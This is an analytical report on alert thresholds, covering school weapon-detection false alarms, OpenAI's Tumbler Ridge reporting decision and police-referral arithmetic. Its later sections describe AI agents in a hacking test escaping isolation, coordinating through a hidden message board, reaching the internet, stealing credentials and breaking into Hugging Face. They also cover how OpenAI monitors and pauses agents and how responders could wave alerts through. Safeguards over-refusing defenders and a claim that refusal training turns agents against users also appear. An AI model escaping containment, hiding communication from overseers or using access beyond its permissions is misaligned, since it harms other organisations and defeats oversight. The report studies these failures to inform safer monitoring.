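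An alert is useful only if someone can help the student. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher quoted by Newsday, said that sending more alerts to schools with too few counsellors won't improve suicide prevention.

### The snack bag at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. A system called Omnilert, which searches school camera footage for guns, flagged him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

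1. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert sent an alert.
2. By 7:06 the district's safety staff and a police department official had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
3. At 7:17 the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
4. At 7:23 the first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that he later said to a television station, "was I about to die?"

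The Banner reported that Omnilert's reviewers thought the picture showed a gun and forwarded it. The district's staff correctly decided that it didn't, but the correction didn't reach everyone who had received the alarm. A state inspector general found that the alert had gone to 15 people. The principal had opened the video on a phone and zoomed in on Allen's hand, which could make it easy to overlook the message cancelling the alert.

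Staff had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Banner's account of the inspector general's report. The principal took one alert too seriously, even though this record could have taught staff to ignore them, perhaps because any one school sees only a few or because missing a real gun would be unforgivable.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same system but sends alerts only to its security team. Its security director said the district had had no false positives, but he also described alerts for toy weapons, which are false alarms too. In those cases, he said, the district sends principals pictures of the flagged students to identify them, then calls the parents.

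The inspector general found no racial bias in Omnilert's alert. Allen is Black, and his grandfather doubts that finding. He also asks whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which no one could determine by testing the software. A month after the incident, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

Omnilert's system also missed a real gun in a school shooting in Nashville. The company said the weapon hadn't been visible to the camera, Latin Opinion Baltimore reported. If so, a lower detection threshold would have produced more alerts like Allen's without catching that gun.

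### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The strongest argument for reporting more people comes from the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and then herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before it would call the police. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. So the automated system caught the account, and the failure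 to alert police came from OpenAI's threshold for contacting them.

People still dispute how that decision came about. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that safety staff recommended calling the police but that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that this claim rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Until the conversations are public, outsiders can't judge whether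 they looked much worse than those of other people who write about guns.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. She said a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to report them, and that it would now report the account it banned in June 2025. She dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter of February 26, so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. If so, rechecking accounts banned under the old rules might have led OpenAI to call the police in time. OpenAI also learned only after the shooting that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. A ban without a report can therefore leave a dangerous person free to continue, without alerting anyone who might intervene.

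Altman apologised to the town in April. DW reported that the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later. But even a modest chance of saving eight people easily justifies a visit to one troubled teenager, and a company should accept quite a few mistaken visits for the same chance.

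### How good the reviewers have to be

The number of mistaken visits would depend on how many people the detector flags. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users, 100 of whom are seriously planning to kill someone, and the detector catches 80 of them but also wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless users each week. It would flag about 100,000 harmless people a week, and about one in 1,250 flagged people would be a real threat. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 8,300 hours a week, or more than 200 full-time reviewers.

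Let $T$ be the number of true flags, $F$ the number of false ones and $d$ the share of true flags that reviewers pass on. If at least a share $q$ of police reports must concern real threats, the largest share of false flags that reviewers can wrongly pass on is

$$f_{max} = \frac{d\,T\,(1-q)}{q\,F}$$

The table assumes that reviewers pass on 90% of the true flags, or 72 a week.

| False flags passed on | Harmless people reported per week | Share of reports that are true |
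|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.14% | 140 | 34% |
| 0.07% | 70 | 51% |

For a third of the reports to be correct, reviewers would have to dismiss about 99.86% of the false flags and still recognise nine out of ten real threats. This is more feasible than it sounds, because many false flags would come from novelists, gamers and students, whom a reviewer could recognise quickly. It would be harder to recognise angry people who describe violence but will never commit any.

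A second, slower review reduces the number of false reports. If the first reviewers forward 1% of the false flags, and investigators then clear 90% of those while keeping 90% of the real threats, about 65 real threats and 100 harmless people remain. The share of true reports rises from 7% to 39%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the cases that fooled the first reviewers are likely to fool the investigators too.

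Someone who thinks about Tumbler Ridge may find a one-third standard far too strict. Suppose a massacre is 100,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, and visiting a real attacker prevents the massacre one time in ten. Each visit to a real attacker then does as much good as 10,000 mistaken visits do harm, so the police should visit anyone whose probability of being a real threat exceeds 0.01%. By this reasoning the company should skip the reviewers and report all 100,000 people every week, because even the unreviewed flags in the example are well above that threshold, at 0.08%.

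The reasoning fails because its numbers would change if police received five million reports a year. They could not visit everyone promptly, and they would soon stop taking the reports seriously. A visit's chance of preventing an attack would fall far below one in ten, and visits would sometimes go as badly as the one at Kenwood. The severe harm a missed attack could cause is a good reason to pay for more and better reviewers, and to report people on less than clear proof, but it can't justify sending the police every flagged conversation.

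### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police and similar agencies from July to September 2026, or about 15 a week (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). For a service with a billion weekly users, that would be one referral a week for every 65 million people. OpenAI evidently reports only a tiny fraction of its users, but that rate doesn't show whether it reports the right ones. Rijo notes that the company didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

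OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

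His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A message can read differently if it answers a question or continues a story, and *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) cites experts who stressed the need to examine whole conversations. His release doesn't clear him, since *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) attributes it to delays in the investigation. OpenAI cited the case as a success before a court had decided it. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a man lost contact with his son and nearly two months of his freedom.

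New rules announced in October add a milder step before a police report. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, as Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports. A crime writer flagged by mistake could probably tolerate a pause. But ending a chat could be dangerous if it is the only conversation in which a violent person is being talked down.

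OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and then one every six months, but it hasn't promised to include any particular error rates. It lets people appeal bans but hasn't published how many appeals succeed. That count would help show how often bans are mistaken, though it would miss people who are too embarrassed or frightened to appeal. To learn how many police referrals were false alarms, OpenAI would need to ask the police what they found.

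### Fear of being reported

People who think an honest message could lead to a police visit or a call to their parents may decide not to write it. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports that about 1.2 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that suggest suicidal planning. OpenAI directs these users to helplines and refers users to the police only for threats to others, but a frightened user may not know this. If fear kept 1% of them silent, 12,000 people a week would not be directed to a helpline.

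The 1% is only an illustration, and there is little evidence that monitoring deters students from asking for help. An Associated Press article that Newsday republished cites experts who say that children need some privacy to express their feelings. Journalism students in Lawrence persuaded their school to exempt their files from Gaggle, arguing that monitoring would discourage critical reporting on school staff. Their concern was journalism, so their case is weak evidence about whether a depressed student would stop asking for help.

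OpenAI has the data for a better test. It could check whether users became less likely to disclose violent or suicidal thoughts after news of its police referrals spread, and whether the change was larger in countries where the news got more attention. A fall in disclosures of violent thoughts could also mean that dangerous people had moved to another chatbot. OpenAI doesn't send suicidal conversations to the police, so a fall in disclosures of suicidal thoughts would be a clearer measure of misplaced fear.

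## Case reports from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial AI models, safeguards blocked them. Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had looked into a true alarm about the tests and let them continue.

### How safeguards blocked the investigators

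According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed an intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The logs contained more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. The responders wanted AI agents to read them all, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The responders then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines instead.

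Hugging Face doesn't say how long the blocks delayed the work, and it doesn't report any damage from the delay. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but that compares GLM 5.2 with slower methods, not with a commercial model that had agreed to help. The figure is more useful as a rough guide to how much time a company with no other model could lose to a block. Its analysis would take days, while an intruder might still be inside.

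Hugging Face could switch more easily than most companies, since it works with open-weight models every day and has the hardware to run them. One commenter on the disclosure asked what smaller companies were supposed to do. Another replied that four small desktop machines could run GLM 5.2, but a company would have to buy and set them up before an attack.

The blocks were false alarms, but they resemble the "benign triggers" that security analysts complain about, because an attacker might also paste in a log of failed commands and ask what went wrong. A classifier that reads the request and the answer together could allow a timeline of past events and still block new attack code. However, a good explanation of an attack can help someone repeat it.

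OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the test to measure the models' full hacking ability, so the intruding agents ran without the kind of safeguard that blocked the people investigating them. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were, but noted that the attacker wasn't following any usage policy. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The same safeguards may stop many less capable attackers, but this case provides no evidence about that.

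Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. (A verified-access programme would have to approve them in advance too.) Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

### The alert of June 27

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work in isolation but found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal service and to reach the internet. OpenAI describes several early signs in its technical report on the incident.

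| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board or its significance |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it need not be stopped |
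| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, then rebuilt it. Tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

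OpenAI gives no reason for the June 27 advice. It doesn't mention alarm fatigue or say how many alarms the staff were handling, so there is no basis for blaming the decision on too many false alarms. The responders did investigate the alert, and they correctly identified where the activity came from.

Another possibility is that the responders mistook a true alarm for a false one because they had found a familiar cause. Agents in a hacking test can be expected to scan for ways into other computers whether or not they stay within bounds, so a scan alone is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. But the responders had also found the message board and agents using the shared service to reach other parts of the network. Neither was part of the test, so knowing that a test had caused the activity didn't establish whether the agents were still contained.

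This explanation fits the published facts, but it is a guess about what the staff were thinking. Outside investigators haven't settled it either. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days investigating at OpenAI, but they set out to understand what the agents did rather than how the staff made decisions.

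If the explanation is right, reducing false alarms would not have helped. An exception for hacking tests, the usual remedy for a benign trigger, would have made things worse by hiding the alert. A better remedy would be for responders to check whether the agents have done anything the test doesn't allow, and stop the run if they have.

Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the shared service offline on July 5, but by July 8 agents had found a new way to reach the internet and had rebuilt their message board. Stopping the run in June would have helped most if OpenAI had kept the tests off until it understood how the agents were communicating. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have".

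### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These alerts, which include signs that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. Previously, someone had to make a case for stopping a run.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the monitoring behind the rule. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and available reasoning. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI estimates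 that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's rule sets a precautionary threshold but doesn't give it as a number. According to the technical report, responders must pause unless they "conclusively determine" that an alert is false. If that means being 99% sure, they should pause whenever the chance of a real problem is above 1%. This implies that missing a real problem is about 99 times as bad as pausing for a false alarm.

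If a training run uses 5,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, a false pause of eight hours wastes $120,000. At the 1% threshold, the rule is worth following if a miss would do at least about $12 million of damage, which a break-in at another company could plausibly do. A false pause also does less damage than a false stop that makes a coding agent start again, because a training run can usually resume from a saved copy.

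If responders get two severe alerts a day, nearly all false, and run out of time to clear a quarter of them, they will pause about 180 harmless runs a year. At $120,000 each, that is about $22 million in idle chips, plus the delay to research. Some pauses could last much longer than eight hours. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed some types of work one by one before letting them restart.

Thirty minutes is short for this kind of investigation. On July 19, OpenAI stopped the tests more than five hours after the first alert, and it did not connect them with Hugging Face until the next day. A half-hour limit will therefore pause runs that are hard to understand as well as those that are likely to be dangerous.

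But on July 11, the agents took only 26 minutes to go from first extracting confidential data from Hugging Face to sharing its credentials with one another. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the monitoring system to issue an alert, so an agent could have an hour before anyone pauses it, even if everyone meets the targets.

The rule might have helped on July 19. If it had applied to that day's first alert, at 12:03 UTC, responders would have had to clear the alert or pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43. However, the alert came from an ordinary cybersecurity tool and may not have looked severe enough to trigger the rule.

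### What could lead staff to wave alerts through

Responders can avoid a pause by declaring the alert false, so the rule's strictness depends on how much evidence they need to do that. On June 27, they had a correct but incomplete explanation. A responder in the same position might now report that the scan came from a hacking test, close the alert within half an hour and comply with the new rule as written. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define a false alarm as an alert about activity that stayed within the agent's permissions, not just activity with a known cause.

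Repeated false alarms would make such shortcuts more tempting. If the same kind of test triggers a false alarm every week, responders will learn which explanation usually works. Researchers whose runs keep stopping would have reason to press for quick clearance. Managers could also reduce the number of pauses by classifying fewer alerts as severe, which would weaken the rule's protection without changing its wording.

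OpenAI is working on tools that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown would remove the temptation to dismiss an alert, but also the person who might recognise a false one, so OpenAI would need a lower false positive rate or have to accept more lost work.

### Would the new monitors have caught it?

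OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI gives no false positive rate, so this claim doesn't show how well the monitors distinguish an attack from harmless activity, since a monitor that paged the team ten times every day would also have paged them in time.

The claim is also weak evidence of a high detection rate, because so many agents were involved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 took part in the attack. If detections were independent, a monitor that detects only 1% of misbehaving agents would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of 700. With only 100 agents active early on, the chance would still be 63%. In practice, detections would be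 correlated, which would lower both numbers. Still, OpenAI could probably catch another large group with a fairly high threshold and few false alarms. Catching an agent that acts alone would take a much more sensitive monitor.

The test may have been too easy in other ways. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, their success on the same incident doesn't show how they would do on a different one. The agents also wrote openly about their plans in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Other research has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026).

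Part of the improvement probably comes from monitoring more work, not from thresholds. OpenAI's monitors of this kind already covered much of its employees' use of coding agents, but they were not running on these tests. Extending them to more work catches problems nobody was looking for, but it also adds false alarms, even if the error rate stays the same. Paging someone earlier also helps only if that person acts on it, and OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in.

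### Campos's hypothesis

A refusal normally leaves the user without help, but Simeon Campos (simeon_c, 2026) argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* that safeguards against misuse can do worse by making an agent act against its own user. He had recently seen an incident in which his cofounder, Davidad, got what Campos calls the functional equivalent of "I'm afraid I can't do that", and he describes it as a direct consequence of the safeguards.

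That causal claim is a hypothesis. Developers train models to resist long and clever attempts to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Campos thinks resistance that strong has to become part of the model's values, and that it makes the model "paranoid" about anything close to the forbidden subjects. Near those subjects, the model may then treat an honest user as an opponent or try to gain power. He suspects, less confidently, that separate content filters have a similar effect, because a filter can end the agent's session.

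The first part of this argument has some support. Lu and colleagues found that training a model to refuse harmful prompts also made it refuse harmless prompts that resembled them. But refusing to answer is very different from working against the user, and their experiments don't show that one leads to the other.

Campos also points out that recent incidents cluster around cybersecurity. The Hugging Face case is poor evidence for his explanation, because OpenAI ran those models with reduced safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This doesn't refute Campos, because those additions aren't refusal training, but it does show that some safeguards can reduce this kind of misbehaviour. A simpler explanation for the cluster is that cybersecurity tests give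 agents hacking tools and difficult targets.

Campos proposes three experiments:

1. Give models a series of prompts that range from close to cybersecurity to clearly unrelated, and measure how often they act against the user or seek power. Campos predicts a steep rise near cybersecurity. Outside researchers could do this, but a rise alone wouldn't show that safeguards caused it.
2. Have AI companies estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models. If closed models account for more than half, Campos would remove the cybersecurity safeguards built into them.
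3. Compare models with reduced and normal safeguards, each with content filters that range from none to very strict. This is the best test of the hypothesis because it changes the safeguards themselves.

The cutoff in the attack survey excludes attacks that safeguards prevent. Suppose attackers try to use closed models 1,000 times and safeguards stop 900 of those attempts, while another 80 attacks succeed using open-weight models. Closed models then account for 56% of successful attacks, even though their safeguards stopped 90% of attempts. Some of the blocked attackers might have switched to open-weight models, but the survey wouldn't show how many.

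Campos's current best guess is that companies should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including the filters, and help defenders adopt AI. For biology, he would keep the classifiers but remove the safeguards trained into the model. He says a decision this consequential needs experimental evidence first. If the safeguards do cause hostile behaviour, counting refusals would not measure their most serious harm.

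### What single cases can show

The Hugging Face case shows that cybersecurity filters can hinder people with an urgent need, and that investigating a true alarm doesn't guarantee safety. But a single case can't establish how often either problem occurs.

The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A company has a reason to say publicly that a safeguard blocked its investigation, but an attacker stopped by the same safeguard will probably keep quiet. The forum post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents happened to attack another company. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has publicly reported only 27 incidents (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of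 AI agents*). If these unproven allegations are true, about two-thirds of the incidents are missing from the public record, and they could include both near-disasters and cases where an alarm worked well.

The June 27 advice may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Judging it fairly requires knowing how many other alerts OpenAI's staff had traced to a test and left alone, and how many of those tests turned out to be harmless. Providers could check how many of the cybersecurity sessions they blocked belonged to people responding to an attack. OpenAI and the providers that blocked Hugging Face may already have the records needed for these counts.
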